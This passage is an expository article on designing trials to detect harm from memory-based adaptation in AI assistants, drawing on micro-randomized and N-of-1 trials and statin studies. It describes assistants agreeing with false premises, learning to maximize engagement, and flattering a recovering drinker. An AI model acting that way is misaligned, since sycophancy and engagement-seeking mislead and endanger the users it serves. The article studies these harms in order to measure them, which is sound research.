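A larger project involves Wysa, a mental-health chatbot. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned series of trials with Americans aged 45 or over who have chronic pain along with depression or anxiety. A four-week pilot comes first, followed by two to four micro-randomized trials of 12 weeks each. In the first 12-week trial, 75 people would sometimes receive an extra notification, for instance after a day without opening the app, and 46 would never receive one. Recruitment began in June 2025 and was due to finish in 2026.

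These trials randomize notifications, not the chatbot's replies. Their proximal outcome is engagement with the app, which is defensible for a self-help programme that people tend to abandon. The researchers also track depression and anxiety as the distal outcome. Engagement would be a poor proximal outcome for a general assistant, because the assistant may already be learning to maximize it.

### An invented trial of a memory profile

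The following trial and its results are invented. Suppose 400 users of an adapting assistant each have 40 sessions over about three months. At the start of every session, the system randomly either gives the model the user's memory profile or withholds it, with equal probability. The proximal outcome is *wrongful agreement*, meaning the assistant goes along with something false.

In each session, the participant pastes in one prepared question that rests on a false premise and touches on their own life. The question is prepared because most sessions would otherwise contain no false claim, and memory may change which claims people make, so sessions with users' own mistakes would not be comparable between the two conditions. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that give too much weight to what they remember, contains questions of this kind. One, for a user who works at an electric-car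 company, rests on the false premise that electric cars never cause any emissions. Raters who don't know the condition then judge the assistant's reply.

The 400 users produce 16,000 sessions, about 8,000 in each condition. The raters find wrongful agreement in 30% of the sessions with the profile and 24% of those without. The estimated effect is

0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

Its standard error, if every session counts as independent, is

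√(0.30 × 0.70 / 8,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 8,000) ≈ 0.007,

which gives a 95% interval of 6 ± 1.4 points, or 4.6 to 7.4. For yes-or-no outcomes, Lin and Qian express the effect as the logarithm of a ratio. Here that is ln(0.30/0.24) = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22, meaning that wrongful agreement is a quarter more frequent with the profile.

The interval is a little too narrow, because it assumes that the profile affects all users equally. If the true effect differs between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error becomes

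√(0.007² + 0.10² / 400) ≈ 0.0086,

and the interval widens to between 4.3 and 7.7 points. Longer participation would shrink only the first term under the root. To shrink the second, the researchers need more users. And precise as the average is, it reveals almost nothing about any one person. With 20 sessions of each kind, a single user's own difference has a margin of about 27 points either way.

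Skipped questions could account for the result. If participants skipped the prepared question in a fifth of the sessions with the profile, and the assistant would have answered all of those correctly, the true rate would be 0.8 × 30% = 24% and there would be no effect. This is an extreme case, but a trial report should include such a calculation and the number of skipped questions in each condition.

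The 6-point result also depends on how often this trial supplies the profile. It describes users whose assistant has remembered them in about half of their earlier sessions, and who may have learned to explain themselves again each time. Consumer assistants normally have memory on all the time, so the researchers could come closer to ordinary use by supplying the profile with a probability of 90%. That would leave only 1,600 sessions without it and raise the margin of error from 1.4 points to 2.2, which seems acceptable. A learning algorithm could also set the probability, but that would add complications.

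### What to randomize, and what to compare it with

Switching a profile on may change several things at once. Jain and colleagues treat system prompt instructions and the memory profile as separate parts of personalization, and note that little is known about how each contributes to sycophancy. A trial can randomize the profile and an instruction to personalize separately. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which an AI argued for its own ranking of some companies. The researchers switched personalization of style and personalization based on the participant's circumstances on or off independently, but each participant saw only one combination.

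An assistant's tone is easy to vary for the same person. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant did ten tasks in random order, some without AI, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots differed only in their standing instructions. In a trial with people's real problems, it would be better to compare the ordinary tone with a franker one than to make the assistant flatter people on purpose.

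A third candidate is challenge, meaning whether the assistant gives the user a reason to think again. Most sessions offer nothing to challenge, so the system would randomize this only when a user announces a decision or states a firm opinion, perhaps in the middle of a conversation. The outcome could be whether the user still holds to the decision a few days later and is content with it. Researchers can randomize memory, tone and challenge in the same trial, as HeartSteps did with its activity suggestions and a separate evening prompt to plan the next day. Every session then contributes to the estimates for both memory and tone, so testing both requires hardly any more users than testing one.

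With real users, a neutral text about as long as the assistant's memory is a better control than an empty memory. Emptying the memory removes what the model knows about the user, but it also shortens the text before the question, and in Jain and colleagues' study even unrelated conversations made some models more agreeable. Laboratory studies can insert a stranger's profile instead, but real users would get baffling replies. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, the protocol of a trial about recording meals, similarly uses a neutral reminder as its control instead of silence, so any difference comes from what a reminder contains. Chatbot trials have no settled standard for controls. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) have only recently set out a plan to review what such trials use, in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention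 Trials*.

Users will notice when an assistant forgets their daughter's name, however good the control text is. Some will type the missing facts in again, which makes the two conditions more alike and the estimated effect smaller. The researchers also have to decide whether a session without the profile may still add to it. If they allow this, the trial randomizes only the *reading* of memory, and the profile grows at its normal pace. Blocking additions separates the two conditions more cleanly, but the profile then grows half as fast as in ordinary use. Allowing additions is probably better for the invented trial, which is meant to measure how an ordinary profile affects a reply.

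### When a user is in crisis

If a participant writes that she wants to die, the trial should not randomize the reply. It should treat her as unavailable, and the assistant should respond in whatever way the developer believes is safest. HeartSteps sent nothing when a participant was unavailable, but an assistant has to reply, and neither condition is clearly the safe one. Without her profile, the assistant may lack the information that she mentioned an overdose last month, but with it, the assistant may be more likely to agree with her that nothing can help. The protocol therefore needs a separate rule for unavailable users, which might give the model the safety-related facts from memory, add strict instructions for crises and offer the user contact with a person.

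The system has to check for a crisis before it randomizes a session, using the opening message and recent sessions. It should treat doubtful cases as crises, because a false alarm loses only one session's data. Some crises will still emerge partway through a conversation. The safety rule then overrides the assigned condition, but the analysis must still count the session under that condition. Dropping the session would repeat the problem in Louie and colleagues' trial and could remove the sessions in which memory did harm.

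Cheng and colleagues take the simpler precaution of excluding people with frequent active suicidal thoughts. Either way, the estimated effect covers only the people and moments that the researchers judged safe to randomize, and the worst harm may happen among those they excluded. Klasnja and colleagues suggest an additional analysis that treats availability as an outcome. If crises make users unavailable more often after sessions with the profile than after sessions without it, that is evidence of harm that the main analysis would miss.

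### What withholding the profile cannot undo

When the system withholds the profile for one session, the user still remembers earlier sessions. She may have grown fond of the assistant, picked up a false belief from it, or stopped asking her friends for advice. These effects are present in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure them.

Suppose the outcome is a user's confidence in a mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the assistant reads the user's profile today, confidence rises by 1 point, and each earlier session in which it read the profile still adds 0.5 points. By the fortieth session, users in both conditions have had about 20 such sessions, which add about 10 points in each condition, so the comparison shows a difference of 1 point. But a user who had always had memory would be 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5 points above one who had never had it, so the trial would miss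 nearly all of the harm even though it measured the causal excursion effect correctly.

Researchers can recover some of this from the same data. Klasnja and colleagues describe a HeartSteps user who ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar but goes there the next day without a prompt. Because earlier sessions were also randomized, an analyst can look for such lagged effects by comparing sessions that came after one with the profile to sessions that came after one without it. Longer delays are harder to study. Lin and Qian's definition for delayed outcomes covers one action followed by a stretch of no action. If that stretch lasts nine sessions and the odds are even, only one sequence in 2⁹ = 512 fits the definition. Qian and colleagues describe another version that averages over what happens in the later sessions and so uses all the data, but it still measures what a single session adds.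 Effects on a distal outcome are even harder to estimate.

The more direct remedy is to randomize some users only once, to have memory always or never. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study that did this over several sessions. The chatbot remembered nothing for one group, remembered earlier sessions for another, and started with answers from a survey for a third. One trial can also use both kinds of randomization. Qian and colleagues give the example of BariFit, a 120-day programme for people who had had weight-loss surgery. It randomized the method of setting step goals once per person and the activity suggestions up to five times a day.

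Randomizing each user only once gives a less precise estimate, because it compares different people. Suppose that in the invented trial 200 users always had memory, 200 never did, and users' own rates of wrongful agreement varied with a standard deviation of 15 points. With the same 16,000 sessions, the margin of error would be about 3.2 points instead of 1.4.

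## How does an N-of-1 trial work, and can it show that one user is being harmed?

In the invented trial of a memory profile, the average across 400 users was precise, but each user's own result had a margin of error of about 27 points either way. An *N-of-1 trial* is designed to produce a result for one person, who alternates between conditions in random order. (N is the usual symbol for the number of participants.) Psychologists have experimented on single people for more than a century, and the physician Gordon Guyatt promoted the method's use in medicine from the 1980s. De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025) report in *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* that over 2,000 patients have taken part in published trials, and they include suspected harm among the questions that suit the design.

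### Pairs of periods in random order

A trial of amitriptyline for fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain, shows the usual arrangement. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (Tang and Landes, 2020) describes how Jaeschke and colleagues ran 23 separate trials, one per patient. Each patient went through three to six pairs of two-week periods, taking the drug in one period of each pair and a *placebo*, a tablet without the active ingredient, in the other, in random order. Patients filled in a symptom questionnaire every week. The difference between the two periods was the result for that pair, and the average over all of a patient's pairs guided the decision on whether that patient should stay on the drug.

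Pairing keeps the two conditions close together in time, so a slow change in the illness affects both about equally. Repeating the pairs shows whether a difference recurs. *Blinding* means neither the patient nor the doctor knows which tablet the patient is taking, so their expectations can't favour one condition.

*Carryover* is an effect of one period that persists into the next and makes the two harder to compare. The usual precaution is a *washout*, which gives the earlier effect time to fade before measurement begins. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, advises researchers to allow enough washout and, if necessary, to measure only towards the end of each period. Some designs are meant to correct for carryover afterwards, but Senn considers their assumptions implausible.

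Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, describes a trial in which two researchers tested themselves over eight three-day periods. In some periods, they slept no more than four hours on the first night, then at least six hours on each of the next two nights as a washout. Only one researcher collected enough glucose monitor data. The planned analysis found that a short night slightly raised blood sugar (p = 0.02), but after the researchers adjusted the model, no clear effect remained (p = 0.66). Different analyses of one person's data can easily lead to different conclusions, so researchers should choose the method in advance.

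An N-of-1 trial estimates an average over periods within one person, whereas the causal excursion effect in a micro-randomized trial is an average over people. Daza points out that an N-of-1 trial also assumes a stable effect that recurs each time the person returns to the same trial condition, while a micro-randomized trial allows the effect to change from one decision point to the next. For this reason, *N of 1 trials and the optimal individualisation of drug treatments*, the protocol of a systematic review, recommends the design for chronic, stable medical conditions and for drugs that ideally take effect and wear off quickly. An assistant that is still building its memory profile of a user may not have a stable effect.

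### Muscle pain and statins

The clearest example of N-of-1 trials testing a suspected harm involves statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Most people who start taking statins stop, usually because of symptoms such as muscle pain. Yet in blinded trials with more than 80,000 participants, people on statins had no more of these symptoms than people on placebo. That average is little comfort to a patient whose legs hurt, so two British teams offered such patients individual N-of-1 trials.

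Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021) describe the larger one, StatinWISE, in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*. It enrolled 200 people who had stopped taking a statin because of muscle symptoms or were thinking of stopping. Each had six two-month periods, three on a statin and three on an identical-looking placebo. They rated their symptoms from 0 to 10 on each of the last seven days of a period, which left about seven weeks for the effects of the previous treatment to wear off (the washout). Among the 151 people with ratings from both conditions, symptoms were 0.11 points lower on the statin, with a 95% interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher. For the group as a whole, this rules out all but a very small harm.

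At the end, 113 people received their individual results. For 17 of them, the average score had been at least one point higher on the statin, and the researchers told them that statins might be contributing to their symptoms. Nine of the 17 still planned to go back on statins. With only three periods on the statin and three off it, some people would show a one-point difference by chance even if the statin had no effect on anyone. The individual results therefore can't show which of the 17, if any, the statin harmed. Separating real differences from chance requires analyzing many people's results together.

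StatinWISE also could not explain why these patients had felt so bad in the first place. SAMSON, which Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) report in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, added a third condition for that purpose. Its 60 participants had all abandoned statins because of intolerable symptoms within two weeks of starting. Each received twelve bottles, one per month and in random order: four with statin tablets, four with placebo and four empty. They rated their symptoms daily on a phone app, from 0 to 100. These were the averages:

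| Month | Symptom score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 |
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 |

Taking a statin tablet raised the score by 8.3 points over taking nothing, and taking a placebo raised it by 7.4. So about 90% of the extra symptoms came from taking a tablet that might be a statin. This is the *nocebo effect*, in which expecting harm produces real symptoms. Without the empty bottles, the researchers could not have told these symptoms apart from aches the participants would have had anyway.

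The team had planned to calculate that percentage for each person, but this failed. Some participants felt no worse, or even better, on statins than on nothing, so the calculation divided by numbers close to zero. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with an interval from −62 to 67. A trial that reports to individual users should give the difference in points instead of a percentage.

### People who leave, and people who get an answer

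Of the 200 people in StatinWISE, 86 did not finish. Intolerable muscle symptoms led 18 to withdraw during a statin period and 13 during a placebo period. The difference may well be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a risk nearly three times as high on statins as on placebo. Anyone who leaves early gets an unreliable answer or none, and the people a treatment harms most have the strongest reason to leave.

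SAMSON handled this better. Participants who couldn't bear a month's tablets could stop taking them and start again with the next month's bottle. The main analysis replaced the lower scores recorded after they stopped with statistical estimates, because those scores would have made the tablets look milder than they were. Half of the participants stopped early in at least one month. They cut short 21.6% of statin months and 17.2% of placebo months, again without a clear difference. Even so, 11 of the 60 did not complete the year. One had marked symptoms in both of their statin months and left before trying the placebo, so nobody can tell whether the statin caused them.

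A trial of an assistant could copy this rule. A user who finds a week unbearable could switch to the other condition until the next period begins, and the analysis could count how often the user left each condition early.

Both trials gave participants something useful. In StatinWISE, 99 of the 113 participants who received their results called the trial helpful, and half of SAMSON's participants were back on statins six months after it ended. But neither trial had a comparison group that received only ordinary medical advice. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* says a possible reason few doctors use such trials is the lack of evidence that they improve outcomes over usual care.

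### Four explanations for feeling worse

In *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) use the two trials to distinguish four sources of a reported side effect. All four have counterparts in a user who feels worse since her assistant began to remember her:

| Source | Patient on a statin | User of an adapting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant background symptoms | Aches all year, with or without tablets | Low mood that began before she used the assistant |
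| A passing problem | Pain that flares up and subsides by itself | A bad month at work |
| Expectation | Feels as ill on placebo as on the statin | Has read that AI memory is manipulative and feels watched |
| The treatment itself | Feels worse on the statin than on placebo | Feels worse with adaptation than without it, even when she can't tell which she has |

People usually look for the cause of their symptoms by stopping the treatment and seeing what happens. But they tend to stop when they feel worst, and most people improve after an unusually bad spell whatever they do. They tend to restart when they feel well and have little room to improve. In SAMSON, symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped the statin and 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo, so a quick recovery did not show that the statin had caused the symptoms.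 Similarly, if a user turns off an assistant's memory after a bad week and feels better a few days later, that does not show that the memory was causing harm.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead in the other direction too. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships once a day for five days. With each session they felt closer to it and found it more useful, at much the same rate whether or not it remembered them. Somebody who turned memory on at the start of such a week would probably conclude that memory had caused the change. A random schedule avoids these errors because how the user feels doesn't determine when the condition changes.

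### An invented trial with one user

Suppose a woman suspects that her assistant's adaptation is bad for her mood. She agrees to a trial of eight pairs of weeks. Each pair has one week with adaptation and one without, in random order. Every Sunday she rates her mood for the week from 0 to 10. Her ratings vary from week to week with a standard deviation of one point for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Over the 16 weeks, her ratings averaged one point lower in the weeks with adaptation.

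Each pair's difference contains the noise of two weeks, so its standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The average of eight differences has a standard error of

1.41 / √8 = 0.5 points.

For a 95% interval, the standard error has to be multiplied by 2.36. The multiplier is larger than the usual 2 because the analyst must also estimate the noise from only eight differences. The result is

−1 ± 2.36 × 0.5 ≈ −1 ± 1.2,

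or from 2.2 points worse to 0.2 points better. After four months, the trial has not established a harm of one point on a ten-point scale, which she would certainly notice in her life. It has not cleared the assistant either, since a harm of two points also lies within the interval. If adaptation really does lower her mood by one point, a trial of this size has only about a 40% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. An 80% chance would take about 18 pairs, or 36 weeks. She also can't check the result every Sunday and stop once it looks convincing, because repeated looks raise the risk of a false alarm unless the analysis allows for them.

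The calculation assumes that the eight differences are independent, meaning that an unusually large difference in one pair doesn't help predict the next. They may not be. If the effect of adaptation rises and falls over months, neighbouring pairs will have similar differences, and the eight pairs will provide less information than eight independent pairs would. Random order within each pair protects against ordinary drift in her mood, which will favour one condition about as often as the other, but it doesn't keep the effect of adaptation constant.

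Tang and Landes calculated how much such *serial correlation* matters. With independent differences, a trial with eight pairs and this amount of noise has an 80% chance of detecting a harm of 1.4 points, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring differences, the harm would have to be 2.4 points to be detected as often. They also reanalysed data from the six fibromyalgia patients with at least four pairs of periods. For one, the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.15, and for two others the new result would have reversed the decision to continue the drug. Their test is still unreliable with so few pairs, because nobody can estimate a correlation well from four or six numbers. De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review in which 83.8% of medical N-of-1 trials did not account for serial correlation.

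### Users can tell when memory is missing

Users can tell from a single sentence that an assistant has no memory, so its absence is harder to disguise than that of a statin, for which a manufacturer can make an identical-looking placebo. For *Know It, Act on It* (2026), researchers asked four models 1,000 questions about a user's own preferences, such as which style of multi-course dining the user enjoys. Without access to earlier conversations, every model got fewer than 3% right. In *Tailored to you*, participants did not know which version they had, but those with a personalised chatbot rated it as more personalised, by about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations.

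This matters most for outcomes that users report themselves, such as mood. In SAMSON, expectation accounted for nearly all of the extra symptoms even though the tablets were indistinguishable. A user who distrusts the assistant's memory may feel worse in every week when she notices it working. Another user may like being remembered and resent having to explain her family again, so her mood drops in the weeks without memory. If adaptation was also making her more isolated, her irritation in those weeks could hide the harm.

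The switch in an assistant's settings is therefore convenient for comparison but a poor placebo. A better one would be a *frozen copy* of the memory profile, saved by the developer on the day the trial begins. The assistant then alternates between this copy and a version that continues to adapt. Both versions have her daughter's name stored. But the comparison covers only what the assistant has learned since that day, because any harm from the older profile is present in both. The frozen copy also goes out of date. By the third month, it may ask about a job interview that she told the assistant about long ago. Freezing works better for adaptation in style, such as an algorithm learning to end replies with a question, because the developer could freeze what the algorithm has learned in one version while both continue to receive new facts.

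A second option is a *neutral profile*, which keeps names, dates, diet and occupation but leaves out emotions, beliefs and inferences about character. The user would find it harder to distinguish from the full profile, and it would stay up to date. The trial would also be more useful because it would test only the part of the profile most likely to do harm. But somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and a model can infer what was left out from a plain fact such as a recent divorce.

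The model should get the same instructions in both versions. In *Tailored to you*, people in the memory condition were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, when it had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suspect this happened because only the personalised versions were instructed to personalise. It would also help to ask the user at the end of each week which version she thinks she had. If she is usually right, the trial should treat her mood ratings with caution and rely more on outcomes that don't depend on her opinion, such as sleep recorded by a watch or independent ratings of the replies.

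SAMSON's third condition, an empty bottle, has no exact counterpart here. A trial could alternate between the adapting version, the frozen copy and memory openly switched off. The first two differ only in adaptation, as long as she can't tell them apart. Any difference between the frozen copy and memory openly off would reflect both her expectations and the loss of what the assistant knew about her, whereas replacing a placebo with an empty bottle takes away nothing useful.

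### Resetting the assistant does not reset the user

A developer can restore an assistant to an earlier state in seconds, but the user's beliefs, habits and attachment carry over, as they do in a micro-randomized trial. Daza notes the same problem in education, where a pupil cannot easily unlearn a skill before the next comparison period.

Longer periods can deal with carryover that fades. Suppose a week with adaptation lowers the woman's mood by one point that week and another half point the next. If she always had adaptation, she would be 1.5 points worse off. The trial with one-week periods would measure a difference of only about 0.75 points on average, because some of the harm falls in weeks without adaptation. With two-week periods and ratings from the second week only, it would measure the full 1.5 points, but eight pairs of periods would take 32 weeks.

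If she is willing to give only 16 weeks, longer periods leave fewer pairs. The margins of error would then be as follows:

| Length of each period | Pairs in 16 weeks | Margin using every week | Margin using only the last week of each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8 | ±1.2 | ±1.2 |
| 2 weeks | 4 | ±1.6 | ±2.3 |
| 4 weeks | 2 | ±6.4 | ±12.7 |

The last margin is wider than the mood scale, mainly because two differences are too few to estimate well how noisy her mood is, so the multiplier rises from 2.36 to 12.7. Senn suggests borrowing an estimate of the noise from other people and giving it limited weight. If it counted as much as ten further differences, the margin of 6.4 would shrink to about 1.1. This assumes that her mood varies about as much as theirs.

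No practical washout will remove a belief that the assistant has confirmed for a year, or bring back friends whom the user has stopped calling. For effects that don't reverse, Daza describes the *multiple baseline design*, in which several people each cross over once, at different times. A developer could give new users an assistant without adaptation and turn adaptation on after four weeks for some, eight for others and twelve for the rest. If mood drops soon after the switch in all three groups, adaptation is a more likely cause than the season or the news. But a single crossover gives much less evidence about an individual than repeated ones, and the design doesn't help someone whose assistant has already been adapting for two years.

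An N-of-1 trial works best for effects that come and go within days, such as irritation after a conversation, lost sleep, or a tendency to accept whatever the assistant last agreed with. For slower effects, finding no difference may only mean that the harm was present in both conditions.

### Building the trial into the assistant

Such trials remain rare, and De Carvalho and colleagues name the burden on patients and clinicians as one of the main reasons. An assistant could take over much of the work by drawing the random order, switching the conditions and asking for the ratings. Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*. (A foundation model, such as a language model, is a large model trained on broad data for many uses.) The model first suggests what might help a person, based on patterns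 in large populations. Where it is too uncertain, the person tests the suggestions in an N-of-1 trial, and the system uses the result to update its picture of that person. They focus mainly on medical treatment, but they also propose comparing ways of personalising the model, including replies with and without memory, by switching between them across sessions or days.

The proposal's advantages are that the user chooses to take part, can see her own result and can keep the data on her own device. But it suggests comparing versions of the model on satisfaction, success at tasks and engagement. By those measures, even a perfectly run trial could favour the assistant that tells the man who had stopped drinking that he can have a glass. To detect harm, the trial needs to measure something the user would care about however pleasant the assistant is, such as the number of days without a drink.

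The framework also combines the person's data with a *prior*, an earlier estimate based on other people. In its invented example, a woman with 12 migraine days a month tests magnesium, regular sleep and a placebo for two fortnights each, and ends with a 90% probability that one treatment reduces her migraine days by at least two a month. If migraine days occurred at random at her usual rate, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about four days a month. Her own data could therefore justify such confidence only if the treatment seemed to remove more than half of her migraine days. With a smaller improvement, much of the 90% would have to come from the prior. Relying on the prior is reasonable if she resembles the people whose data informed it. But a user who is harmed by an assistant's memory when most people enjoy it is by definition unlike them, and in a short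 trial the prior would pull that user's result towards theirs.

### Harm that nobody should repeat

The statin trials studied aches and fatigue. SAMSON excluded people who had suffered dangerous side effects such as rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can damage the kidneys. Nobody would give such a patient the drug four more times to confirm that it was the cause. Rhabdomyolysis is also rare. Statins cause about 0.2 extra cases per 10,000 people treated each year, so it would almost certainly not occur during a trial in one person.

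The design is also unsuitable for studying suicide and psychosis, for the same reasons. A death cannot recur in the next period. A psychotic episode may take weeks to develop and may not end when the trial condition changes, and deliberately returning someone to the suspected cause would be indefensible. The article *N-of-1 trials* calls the design inappropriate for illnesses that appear infrequently, and Konigorski and colleagues rule out self-experiments with high-risk treatments. If the accountant's family had suspected the chatbot early on, they would have been right to stop his use of it and find him a doctor, even though they might then never have learned whether it was the cause.

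## How can harm to a few users be found when the average looks fine?

An N-of-1 trial depends on a user who suspects harm and will put up with months of switching. A developer is more likely to run an A/B test that gives adaptation to half of a large group of users and withholds it from the rest. Suppose that 10% of the users in each half have a bad event within three months, such as a spell of severe low mood. The average effect is zero, which looks reassuring. But each user was in only one half, and nobody knows how they would have fared in the other. Two very different populations would produce the same result:

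| How a user would fare | Nobody harmed | Many harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad event either way | 10% | 0% |
| Bad event only with adaptation (harmed) | 0% | 10% |
| Bad event only without adaptation (protected) | 0% | 10% |
| No bad event either way | 90% | 80% |

### Bounds on the share of users harmed

The test does set limits on the harm. Let *p₁* be the share of users who have the bad event with adaptation and *p₀* the share who have it without. Let *h* be the share whom adaptation harms and *b* the share whom it protects. Users who would have the event either way count equally towards *p₁* and *p₀*, so they cancel out, and

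p₁ − p₀ = h − b.

Since *b* cannot be negative, *h* is at least p₁ − p₀. It cannot exceed *p₁*, because every harmed user has the event with adaptation, or 1 − p₀, because every harmed user escapes it without. Therefore

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

If the rate is 10% in both halves, the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that such bounds are as tight as the data allow. Adding a million users would make the estimates of the two rates more precise but would not narrow the range.

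The same gap exists in drug trials. *Personal perils* (Senn, 2018) discusses a trial of more than 3,000 patients with inflamed gullets. After eight weeks, 92.1% had healed on one drug and 87.3% on the other. The share of patients who would have healed only on the second drug could be anywhere from zero to 7.9%, which is everyone the first drug failed to heal.

The range shrinks to a single number if the event cannot happen without adaptation, because *p₀* is then zero and *h* equals *p₁*. For example, a developer could count exactly how many users are harmed because the assistant brings up a remembered diagnosis while a colleague is looking at the screen. Harm such as low mood can't be counted this way because it has too many other causes.

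Background information that researchers collect before the test can also help. Suppose one user in ten lives alone. Among these users, 30% have the bad event with adaptation and 10% without. Among everyone else, the rates are 7.8% and 10%, so the overall rate is still 10% in both halves of the test. But adaptation must harm at least 20% of those who live alone, which is 2% of all users, so the share of users harmed is between 2 and 10%. The upper limit stays at 10% because, when the event is uncommon in every group, each group's upper limit is its rate with adaptation, and those rates average 10%. For uncommon events, researchers can therefore use background information to prove that adaptation harms some users, but not that it harms only a few.

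Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that offered unemployed people ordinary benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. Replacing private with public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. The minimum share harmed by this change was zero when calculated without background information, but above zero when that information was included, even after allowing for sampling error. So some people who would have found work with private counselling would have stayed unemployed with public counselling, although the method cannot identify them. An assistant's memory profile would provide rich background information, but researchers would need a copy from before the test, because adaptation changes later versions.

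### Chance differences between people

Counting the users who got worse can't replace the bounds. Senn (2004) explains why in *Individual response to treatment*. If 1,000 patients each try a treatment for erectile dysfunction once and 700 succeed, the treatment may work every time for 70% of them, or it may equally work 70% of the time for all of them.

Trying both conditions once per person isn't enough either. Suppose one asthma drug lets every patient breathe out 250 ml more in one second than another drug does, and doctors consider 200 ml a worthwhile gain. If each reading varies by chance with a standard deviation of 100 ml, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 100 ≈ 141 ml. About 36% of patients will show a gain below 200 ml, and a researcher might call them non-responders although the drug helps all patients equally. Chance may also explain why the 17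 people in StatinWISE scored worse on statins.

Senn distinguishes four components of variation:

| Component | In a trial of an adapting assistant |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Adaptation changes users' mood on average |
| Differences between people | Some users are happier than others in both conditions |
| Variation within a person | The same user has good weeks and bad weeks |
| Person-by-treatment interaction | Adaptation really does affect some users differently from others |

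An A/B test can't separate differences between users, differences in how they react to adaptation, and changes in one user from week to week. In *Responder despondency*, Senn (2014) charts every patient's outcome under both treatments, then erases one of each patient's two outcomes at random. The chart still shows the average effect, but no longer shows the individual effects. If each user tries both conditions once, the differences between happy and unhappy users cancel out, but a bad week can still be mistaken for a bad reaction to adaptation.

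Testing the same users more than once can help distinguish harm specific to some of them from chance. *Mastering variation* (Senn, 2014) describes a thought experiment in which patients go through the same drug comparison twice. If those who did badly on the drug the first time tend to do badly again, the response depends partly on the patient. If the first result doesn't predict the second, the apparent differences in response were due to chance.

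Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, put this into a formula. When every person completes *k* pairs of periods, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of their measured effects is

ψ² + 2σ²/k.

Here ψ is the standard deviation of the true effects, which measures the person-by-treatment interaction, and σ is the chance variation in a single period. Researchers can estimate σ from how much the results vary between one person's pairs, then subtract the chance part. If many users complete the 16-week mood trial from the previous section, with eight pairs of weeks and σ = 1, chance contributes 2/8 = 0.25 to the variance of the measured effects. If that variance is 0.5, the other 0.25 comes from real differences between users, so ψ = 0.5. A micro-randomized trial allows a similar calculation if the effect is fairly stable within each person.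 Neither design suits suicide or psychosis, so for those harms researchers have only the bounds.

Some researchers look in ordinary trials for signs that people respond differently to a treatment. *How to Construct, Conduct and Analyze an Exercise Training Study?* recommends comparing how widely outcomes vary in the two groups, since a wider spread under treatment may reflect such differences. In most of the trials covered by the review *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, the spread hardly changed or fell. Liu, Senn and Howard (2025), in *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, regard a marked difference in spread as at most a hint that responses differ. An equal spread is also weak evidence that no users were harmed. If users' mood scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and adaptation lowers the scores of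 2% of users by 3 points, the standard deviation rises by only about 2%.

### Improving one user's estimate with data from others

A *hierarchical model* combines the results of many users to improve the estimate for each. It assumes that users' true effects vary around an average, *T*, in a bell curve with standard deviation ψ, and that each measured effect differs from the true one by chance, with standard error *s*. Araujo and colleagues show that the best estimate for a user is then a weighted average:

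w × (the user's own result) + (1 − w) × T, where w = ψ² / (ψ² + s²).

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls extreme results towards the average. In the 16-week mood trial, *s* is 0.5. If ψ is also 0.5 and the average effect is zero, then *w* is one half. The woman whose mood was a point lower with adaptation gets an estimate of −0.5 instead of −1.0. The uncertainty in this estimate has a standard deviation of

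√(0.5² × 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.35.

Zero is about 1.4 of these standard deviations away, so there is a 92% probability that adaptation lowers her mood, but only an 8% probability that it lowers her mood by a point or more.

It is fair to let other people's results halve hers, because the raw results exaggerate. Of 1,000 such users, about 79 would show a loss of at least one point. Adaptation would actually cause a loss that large for only 23 users, and only 14 of those would be among the 79. A developer who took the raw results at face value would report more than three times as many badly harmed users as there are, and most of the users reported would not have been badly harmed.

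The less users really differ, the more their estimates shrink toward the average. Senn analysed a simulated asthma trial with 12 patients, whose individual gains ranged from 50 to 348 ml around an average of about 195. Most of this range could be chance. By the formula above, the result of a patient who completed all three pairs of treatments gets about a seventh of the weight, so the gain of 348 ml shrinks to about 216. The differences between patients were not statistically significant, but Senn warns that this does not prove that everyone had the same response.

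### When shrinkage hides the worst cases

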